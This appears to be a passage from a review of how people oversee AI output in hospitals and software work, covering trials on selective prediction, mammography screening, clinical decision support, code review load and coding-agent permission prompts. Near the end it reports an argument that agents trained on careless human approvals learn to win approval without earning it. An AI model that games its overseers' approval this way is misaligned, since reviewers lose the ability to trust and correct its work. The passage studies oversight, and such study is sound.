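A hospital could instead hide the AI outputs most likely to mislead, which engineers call selective prediction. They usually estimate its benefit by assuming that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide as she would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

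Each clinician decided on treatment for nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Clinicians had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, an AI system gave a separate score for each disease. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the researchers withheld all the wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers judged the score potentially harmful.

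| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given, of those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed, of those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong scores brought unneeded treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. Accuracy was 55 per cent, not significantly below the 62 per cent without AI, but missed treatments rose significantly. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses, while a real system would have to estimate which of its scores were wrong.

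People may take silence from a warning system to mean that nothing is wrong, because with most alarms it does. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and that an ordinary warning system flags 27 of them and 5 of the 70 others. Only 3 of the 68 patients it doesn't flag have pneumonia, so a doctor who uses it correctly learns that silence means a risk of about 4 per cent. A system that defers to the doctor is silent when it is likely to be wrong, so pneumonia may be just as common among those patients as among the rest, or more so. The screen looks similar, but if the doctor still treats silence as a sign of low risk, she will leave patients with pneumonia untreated.

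The clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the disease could be present or absent when its score was withheld, and they still missed more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that they may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, or that the scores on the screen drew their attention to the other diseases. For example, a high heart failure score with no pneumonia score brings heart failure to mind. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. The clinicians did not simply relax when the system deferred, since they rated those cases as slightly harder.

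Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group had only 78 members, who were older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. A form that required clinicians to decide separately about pneumonia and give their reason might also counteract the habit, though this experiment already asked them to rate the likelihood of each disease.

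### Dividing the cases

A hospital could plan from the start for people to handle the cases its AI system defers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this kind of arrangement in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where human and AI raters checked whether an AI system's statements were true. Using the AI rater's verdict when it was confident and a human rater's when it was not gave better results than relying on either alone. People judged the cases where they could add most, and spent no time overruling confident AI verdicts that were usually right.

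The same researchers also gave the human raters an AI assistant, which improved the raters' accuracy. Raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but relied on it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. This fits the maze example, because evidence helps a rater check a claim without giving her a conclusion to adopt.

In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose a similar division for medication instructions written by a language model. Automatic checks would compare the text with structured data on doses and look for missing safety warnings. Any text that failed would need human approval, while supervisors watched overall trends. Jerry et al. have built the system but have not tested it with users.

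To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose that 80 of the clinic's 1,000 drafts are wrong and an automatic check flags 200, including 60 of the wrong ones. The doctor reads only those 200, and the other 800 go out unread.

| | Drafts read | Errors missed by the doctor | Errors in unread drafts | False corrections | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, catches 75% | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
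| Reads flagged drafts, catches 75% | 200 | 15 | 20 | about 2 | about 37 |
| Reads flagged drafts, catches 95% | 200 | 3 | 20 | about 2 | about 25 |

The last row is plausible because 30 per cent of the flagged drafts contain errors, compared with 8 per cent of all drafts, and because she has five times as long for each. But however careful she is, she can't catch the 20 errors that the check misses. Strictly speaking, the 800 unflagged drafts have no human in the loop, so the clinic should have someone read a random sample of them to find out how many are wrong.

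### Planted errors as a routine control

Airports already test baggage screeners while they work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the software then shows a message that the threat was a test. Over weeks, the airport gets a catch rate for each screener, which it couldn't get from real bombs because they are too rare. The rate covers only the kinds of threat in the picture library, and screeners may come to recognise the pictures.

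The tests may also improve performance. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that short retraining periods, with frequent targets and immediate feedback, helped volunteers keep finding targets when they became rare again. They attributed the extra misses when targets are rare to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target, not in their ability to see it, so retraining that reduces misses also leads to more false alarms.

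Researchers have planted errors in AI output for single experiments, but no one seems to have tested planting them routinely. If a clinic planted an error in one draft in 50 and a doctor reviewed 100 drafts a day, she would meet 40 planted errors in 20 working days. That is as many errors as the second doctor found by rereading 500 drafts in the earlier example, so the clinic could estimate her catch rate about as precisely. The software would also have to stop any altered draft she approved from reaching the patient.

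If 1 per cent of the clinic's other drafts are wrong, planting errors triples the share of wrong drafts she sees. In the earlier model, with a sensitivity of 2 and misses counted as ten times as bad as false alarms, her best catch rate would rise from 44 to 66 per cent, but she would also flag 5.6 per cent of correct drafts instead of 1.6. The measured rate is therefore her rate while the programme is running, and she may do worse if the clinic stops it. Bainbridge's warning that artificial failures undermine trust applies here too, though telling the doctor at once which errors were planted should help.

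### Training and rotation

Hospitals often respond to AI errors by offering a course, but there is little evidence on how well courses work. Neither of Qazi's trials included untrained physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that language models may help doctors more when combined with training in AI, but the evidence for this is a comparison between different studies. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then practised with a chatbot. A trial of this training would also need a group of students who did neither.

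There is better evidence for letting people experience an aid's failures during training than for lectures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, although some complacency remained. A hospital could do the same by letting new doctors practise on drafts with known errors.

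Reviewers can rotate out of checking either to rest or to do the task themselves. European aviation rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray reading, which fits the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested something close to Bainbridge's advice about hands-on control. When participants in a flight simulation briefly took over an automated monitoring task, they noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. For doctors who review AI drafts, both kinds of rotation are still only recommendations. Writing one letter in ten without a draft would take time, but it would preserve some skill and show how often doctors make errors unaided, which hospitals usually don't know.

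### The remedies compared

The experiments measured different things, so the table gives the nearest available result to a catch rate and to a false-correction rate.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on catching errors | Effect on correct output | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues | Right answers despite wrong advice rose from 8% to 27%; later studies found no clear benefit | Possibly about 5 points fewer right answers | A first answer, or a 30-second wait |
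| Fixed reminder | Bo and colleagues | Wrong advice rejected rose from 44% to 56% on logic questions | No loss found | Almost none |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Bo and colleagues | Wrong advice rejected rose from 44% to 62% on logic questions | Right advice adopted fell from 66% to 52%, possibly by chance | Some extra reading |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues | Reasoning score rose by 7.6 points over right and wrong advice combined | Included in the same score | A glance, plus three model ratings per case |
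| Explanations | Five Stanford experiments | Less over-reliance if checking is easier than solving | Depends on the task | Reading and checking the explanation |
| Withholding doubtful output | Jabbour and colleagues | Right decisions rose from 50% to 55% compared with showing wrong scores | Missed treatments stayed at 42%, against 31% without AI | The clinician decides unaided |
| Dividing the cases | Jain and colleagues | Combined accuracy higher than people or AI alone | Included in the same accuracy | Saves time |
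| Planted errors | Wolfe's retraining experiments, without AI | Fewer rare targets missed | More false alarms likely | Reviewing the extra errors |
| Meeting failures in training | Bahner and colleagues | More thorough checking | Not established | Training time |
| Brief return to manual work | Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy | More automation failures noticed afterwards | Not established | Doing part of the work by hand |

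## Field studies in hospitals and clinics

Most tests of the remedies above took place in experiments lasting an hour or two. In a working hospital, reviewers face an AI system's real errors at the rate they actually occur, with patients waiting and colleagues to ask. Researchers can also find out what happened to the patients, but they usually can't measure the catch rate. If a radiologist and an AI system both pass a mammogram as normal, nobody orders a biopsy, and a missed cancer is found only if it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Researchers in field studies therefore often count the errors that people caught without knowing the total.

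### One radiologist instead of two

The best-measured case is breast screening, where the AI systems are classifiers, not generative AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European programmes. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure with AI.

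In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, about nine in ten, and two radiologists read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks that showed suspicious spots. They were also told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

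Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

| | With AI (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
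| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more cancers between screenings. They found 12 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. AI-supported screening therefore met this standard, though the trial did not establish that it reduces these cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening would probably have found some of them at a later stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which is reassuring. But Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never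 have caused harm.

MASAI cannot show what the radiologists added to the AI system, because no group relied on the system alone. The number of readers, the visible scores, the marks and the recall rule also changed together, so the trial measured only the effect of the whole procedure.

### An alert after the radiologist's own reading

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites for the PRAIM study. Two radiologists still read each examination, and each chose whether to use software with AI for it. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them did.

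The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for those it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these examinations without help. If she judged one normal, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Radiologists had used the AI software more often for examinations it tagged as normal, and some used it more than others. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both, and found no sign of remaining bias in a check with a made-up intervention. This is still weaker evidence than MASAI's, which came from random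 assignment. More than half of the increase in detection was in cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156, so they were not accepting alerts automatically.

PRAIM also comes close to measuring how well people catch a classifier's misses. The software computed its tags for every woman but showed them only to radiologists who used it. We can therefore compare examinations tagged "normal" where at least one reader could see the tag with those where no reader could.

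| Examinations tagged as normal | Tag visible | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a meeting of several radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists found proportionally fewer of the cancers the AI system missed when they could see the tag, as automation bias would predict. But the comparison rests on only 45 cancers, and the difference is barely larger than chance would produce. The figures are also raw, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. They discussed and recalled the women at least as often when the tag was visible, which doesn't suggest that they were skimming. Nobody knows how many cancers the radiologists and the software both missed, so neither column shows what share of the software's missed cancers the radiologists found.

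Checking the examinations tagged as normal took many hours and led to many recalls. With the tag visible, radiologists recalled 1,905 women to find the 20 cancers. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, even a single reading of each took about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, instead of 17.6 per cent, and recalls 15 per cent lower. The screening programme can use these figures to decide whether finding the 20 cancers is worth the radiologists' time and the extra recalls.

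### An AI system that checks the clinician

In the German safety net, the person judges first and the machine then checks her judgment, which reverses the usual order with a human in the loop. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model in the same way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. In the first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, an officer wrote her notes and could then press a button for comments from GPT-4o. Between July and September 2024, officers used the tool in 47 per cent of consultations. By September, usage exceeded 80 per cent at one clinic but was about 40 per cent at another.

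Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the Kenyan study mentioned earlier. Harmful recommendations appeared in 115 of the model's responses. Officers fully adopted 25 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48. If partial adoption counts as a miss, officers caught 42 per cent (confidence interval 33 to 51).

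This figure is hard to interpret. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had rated as major concerns, many turned out to be matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who left her own mistake in place could then count as having adopted harmful advice.

This may also explain why officers seemed to prefer bad advice to good. They adopted 58 per cent of the harmful recommendations, but removed or reduced the risk in only 22 per cent of the 547 consultations where their own first notes had raised a safety concern. Officers had to change their plan to accept a correction but could accept an endorsement without doing anything, so a busy officer who changed nothing would produce much the same pattern even without trusting the model.

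A later version ran automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, so officers no longer had to ask for advice. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who read a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when officers had it. The researchers wrote that this result required actively encouraging officers to use the tool.

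Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better with the automatic version. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Penda added no incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

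The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the patients seen with and without AI were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics treat sicker patients, a raw comparison of the two groups is unfair.

The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that, for every 1,000 patients, AI might prevent up to 13 failures or cause one extra. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who used AI. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so these ratings may partly reflect the model's writing rather than the care patients received.

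A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent, so counting alerts as "heeded" would hide many partial corrections. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 28 per cent of cases.

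The order of work determines what happens when people stop paying attention. An officer who ignores AI Consult gives her patient the care he would have had without it, whereas a doctor who approves AI drafts unread passes the AI system's errors on to her patients. When the AI checks the officer's work, it can therefore make care worse than it would be without AI mainly through bad advice that changes a right decision, or if the officer takes less care because she expects it to catch her mistakes. A green signal might also reassure her too much, as a missing score seemed to do in Jabbour's experiment.

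AI Consult does not save writing time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. A clinic that buys a drafting system to shorten its doctors' day would probably not accept AI Consult as a substitute, even if it were safer.

### Colonoscopy after the AI system is switched off

During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Most of the gain came from small adenomas, and the trial did not measure cancer or deaths.

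Bainbridge's theory predicts that doctors who rely on AI will get worse without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested this at four Polish centres with 19 experienced endoscopists. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

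Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in detection, but explanations other than deskilling remain. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. There was no comparison group of centres working without AI over the same six months, so it is unclear whether detection was falling anyway.

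The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period give another reason to doubt that deskilling caused the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI three months earlier. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the software should have made up for much of it. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. But the software may have been less helpful at these centres than in the earlier trial, in which case deskilling could still explain the fall.

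Sánchez classifies the finding as a signal, not an established effect. A stronger replication would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres while others waited, follow the same doctors for more than three months, and record how many patients each doctor sees in a day. MASAI's radiologists continued to read about half of their sessions without AI, so researchers could also check whether their unaided detection fell over the trial's 20 months. However, so much regular practice might protect their skills.

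The skill to work without the software may matter less in a hospital that never switches it off, but people can also stop responding to its prompts while it is on. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that doctors responded less to colonoscopy prompts as the prompts accumulated.

### Errors left in signed notes

No test can check a clinical note the way a biopsy can check the findings of a mammogram or colonoscopy, which may be one reason researchers have measured things other than accuracy. In the review by Strong and colleagues, only 11 of 140 studies concerned administrative work and documentation. Of those 11, nine asked staff about their experience or observed them at work, and only four compared the output with an external correct answer.

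Speech recognition is a useful precedent because it also produces a draft that a doctor must check. In 2018, Li Zhou and colleagues published a study of 217 notes dictated by American clinicians. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the clinician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with the recording.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with at least one error |
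|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 96% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 58% |
| After the clinician signed | 0.3 | 42% |

The transcriptionists removed nearly all the errors. The clinicians' review reduced the number of notes with an error by roughly a quarter, from about 126 to 92. Only about 6 per cent of the errors left in signed notes were clinically significant. The clinicians may have read quickly because they knew a professional had already corrected the text, which is Perrow's objection to adding a second checker.

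These notes came from software that transcribed the clinician's own words. A language model that summarises a conversation makes different mistakes, so the 42 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for generative AI. A hospital that records consultations for an AI scribe could still use the same method and, with patients' consent, compare a sample of recordings with both the draft and the signed note. It would then know how many errors the model made, how many the doctor removed and how many the doctor added.

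### Why field results look better than laboratory ones

In laboratory experiments, wrong AI suggestions badly misled radiologists, including the very experienced ones in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. Yet radiologists in Sweden and Germany found more cancers with AI than without it. This difference has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for other hospitals.

The low prevalence of AI errors in practice explains much of the difference between laboratory and field results. In the experiment by Yan Chen's team, the AI system missed 14 of about 40 cancers, and the typical reader's detection rate for these was 32 percentage points lower with AI than without. That drop would mean missing about 11 per cent of all cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists who could not see the AI results found 1,202 cancers, of which the software had tagged only 25, or 2 per cent, as normal.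 If seeing the tag lowered the detection rate by the same 32 points, radiologists would miss less than 1 per cent of cancers as a result, far less than the gain in detection. This estimate leaves out cancers that nobody found and those the software neither tagged as normal nor flagged. Even so, radiologists could be just as prone to automation bias at work as in the laboratory while screening still improved.

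The redesigned workflows probably helped too. PRAIM's radiologists found roughly 250 more cancers with AI than the adjusted comparison would predict without it, and 204 diagnoses followed accepted alerts. The alerts could account for most of the gain, although the second radiologist would have found some of those cancers anyway. MASAI's sorting by risk may also have helped by making cancer more common in the group that two radiologists read. Suppose that 8 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software puts 7 of them in the riskiest tenth. The two radiologists who read that group will then find cancer in up to 7 women in 100, and people probably search more carefully at that rate than at 8 in 1,000. The eighth woman's cancer becomes harder to find, because she is now among 900 women whose images only one radiologist reads.

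Neither study compared different workflows with the same AI system, so this explanation needs a direct test. A screening programme could randomly assign radiologists to see the AI marks before or after their own reading, and keep everything else the same.

Site selection is harder to rule out. MASAI took place at four sites with one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists read over 5,000 examinations a year. PRAIM included 119 radiologists and five makes of machine, so the benefit probably isn't confined to one unusually good department, but all its sites had chosen to use the software. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which may have left less for AI to improve.

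An AI system can also need adjustment when it moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system performed well on past images from five British screening services. When the researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the distribution of cases had shifted. A hospital that skipped this trial run could see a higher error rate than the published studies reported, and its radiologists would have more mistakes to catch.

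The studies that come closest to measuring a catch rate provide no evidence that people check better at work than in the laboratory. Kenyan clinical officers declined to act on 42 per cent of harmful recommendations, and American clinicians removed the errors from about a quarter of the faulty notes they signed. Both figures have the problems described above, but neither suggests that real patients and professional responsibility are enough to make reviewers catch most errors.

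## Logs, surveys and interviews from software and office work

Software companies keep better records of how people check each other's work than hospitals do. A programmer usually submits a change to shared code as a "pull request". Colleagues can comment on it, approve it or ask for revisions before anyone merges it into the main code. The repository stores every step, so researchers can follow hundreds of reviewers for years without disturbing them. But researchers can't see how carefully a reviewer read the code or which errors everyone missed. Surveys and interviews can add people's own accounts of what they do, though these may be inaccurate.

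### More code for the same reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-authored.

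| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. If the percentages in the table apply to the same months, 110 of every 1,000 changes in early 2025 had no human review. For every 1,000 changes then, there were 3,100 by April 2026, and 992 of them had no human review. The number of changes that people commented on rose from about 390 to 650, but the total number of changes grew much faster.

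Reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-written changes also drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. Review probably declined because there was too much to read, as the earlier review-time calculation would predict.

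Evidence from other organisations is similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed the repositories of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Two thirds of these changes came from people who did not own the code, and such outsiders' changes got less scrutiny than those from core members. But a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record, and some of the closed changes will have been rejected.

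### Why a steady revert rate proves little

The share of changes at the company that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. It should have risen if lighter review had let more bad code through, so the fall is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that review was still working.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers followed their AI-authored changes with fixes no more often than with new features, but the data did not show which file each fix repaired.

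The revert rate also depends on the quality of the code before review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 per cent of changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught half of those, leaving 2 per cent of all changes faulty after review. If AI lowers the share of faulty changes to 2.5 per cent while the catch rate falls to 20 per cent, the result is still 2 per cent. The revert rate would stay flat even though reviewers had become much worse at catching faults, and the company would find out only when it switched to a weaker model or gave the AI harder work.

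Some of the review that disappeared may never have caught many faults, in which case the company lost less protection than the table suggests. But reviewers also read code to learn how it works, and a revert rate cannot measure the loss of that learning.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A coding agent needs checking while it works as well as afterwards, because it can delete files or send data elsewhere before anyone sees the finished code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was for a long time set to ask the user's permission before each action. This put a human in the loop, in the strict sense, dozens or hundreds of times a day.

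Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to describe how people who have to approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate could result from this fatigue, or from an attentive user working with a safe agent. Suppose that two developers each review 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous, and both approve 97 per cent. One refuses nine of the dangerous commands, plus 21 harmless ones that she considers unnecessary. The other approves all ten dangerous commands and refuses 30 harmless ones because they are slow.

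The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they are not simply passive. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users probably reject many plans because they prefer another approach. Like the previous figure, this percentage does not measure how often users catch errors.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. To measure how often they would catch an error, it replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent of testers who saw the command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

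These figures are very low, even compared with those for the flight simulator students, who followed about two thirds of their aid's wrong instructions. However, the testers were not working on their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. They also met only one dangerous command each, and people miss rare targets in any task. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, so independent replication would be valuable.

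### What developers say they do

Logs record that a developer clicked "approve" but not what she looked at beforehand. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work.

- Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits, for example by listing files it must never delete.
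- They then planned the work with the agent, often breaking it into pieces small enough to test separately.
- A few watched the agent as it worked, mostly with quick glances at its log.
- Afterwards they reviewed the result, which was the work they talked about most.

Developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, it might also change other parts of the program, so developers felt they had to reread all of it.

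Most of the developers had found ways to read less. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. Others relied on tests, which is sensible if the tests are good. But if the agent misunderstands the task and also writes the tests, the code and the tests can contain the same mistake. Developers also skimmed the code for anything odd. When they were working on something unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it seems if they tend to make the same mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

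Two of the developers said they read every line. One did so because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. The other had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and recalled, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would record the same thorough review in both cases.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews are good evidence that these shortcuts exist, but they can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many faults get past them.

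### When people misjudge their own work

Surveys cover more people, but usually in less detail. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

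This could be complacency or good judgement. Someone who uses AI to reformat a table has reason to trust it and to think little about the result. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how often the AI was wrong in each of the 936 examples. The survey also relied on workers' own perceptions of their critical thinking, and people who have stopped thinking critically may not notice.

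People can misjudge even simple facts about their own work. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced open-source developers completed tasks with and without AI tools. He and colleagues note that the developers were 19 per cent slower with AI, yet afterwards they estimated that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Tools have improved since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. A developer can check her speed against a clock, but she gets no signal from an error she has missed, so her estimate of the share of errors she catches is likely to be worse than her estimate of her speed.

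Direct observation avoids some of this problem. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They spent two days a week on site and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. In a summary from the university, Counts reports that employees with AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' description of people running several agents at once while writing code by hand.

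The reports of this study suggest that time saved on writing might not become time for checking because people fill it with more work, but they contain no measure of how many errors people caught. The company had not required anyone to use AI, so this can happen without a mandate like the one He and colleagues studied. The logs from He's company also showed modestly longer hours. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent, and developers were active on about one more day a month.

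### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues combine evidence of this kind into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing agents takes more attention than people can give, so people approve work without thinking, and that people lose the skill to judge the work because the agent now does it. Developers may then train new agents on these careless approvals, which makes the agents better at getting approval without doing work that deserves it.

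The steps of this argument have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls as approvals pile up | Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% of dangerous commands early and 5% late | Independent tests on people's own projects |
| Overseers replace careful reading with shortcuts | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | How many errors the shortcuts let through |
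| Long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs | Studies of other tasks, such as colonoscopy and essay writing | Measurements of people who oversee agents for months |
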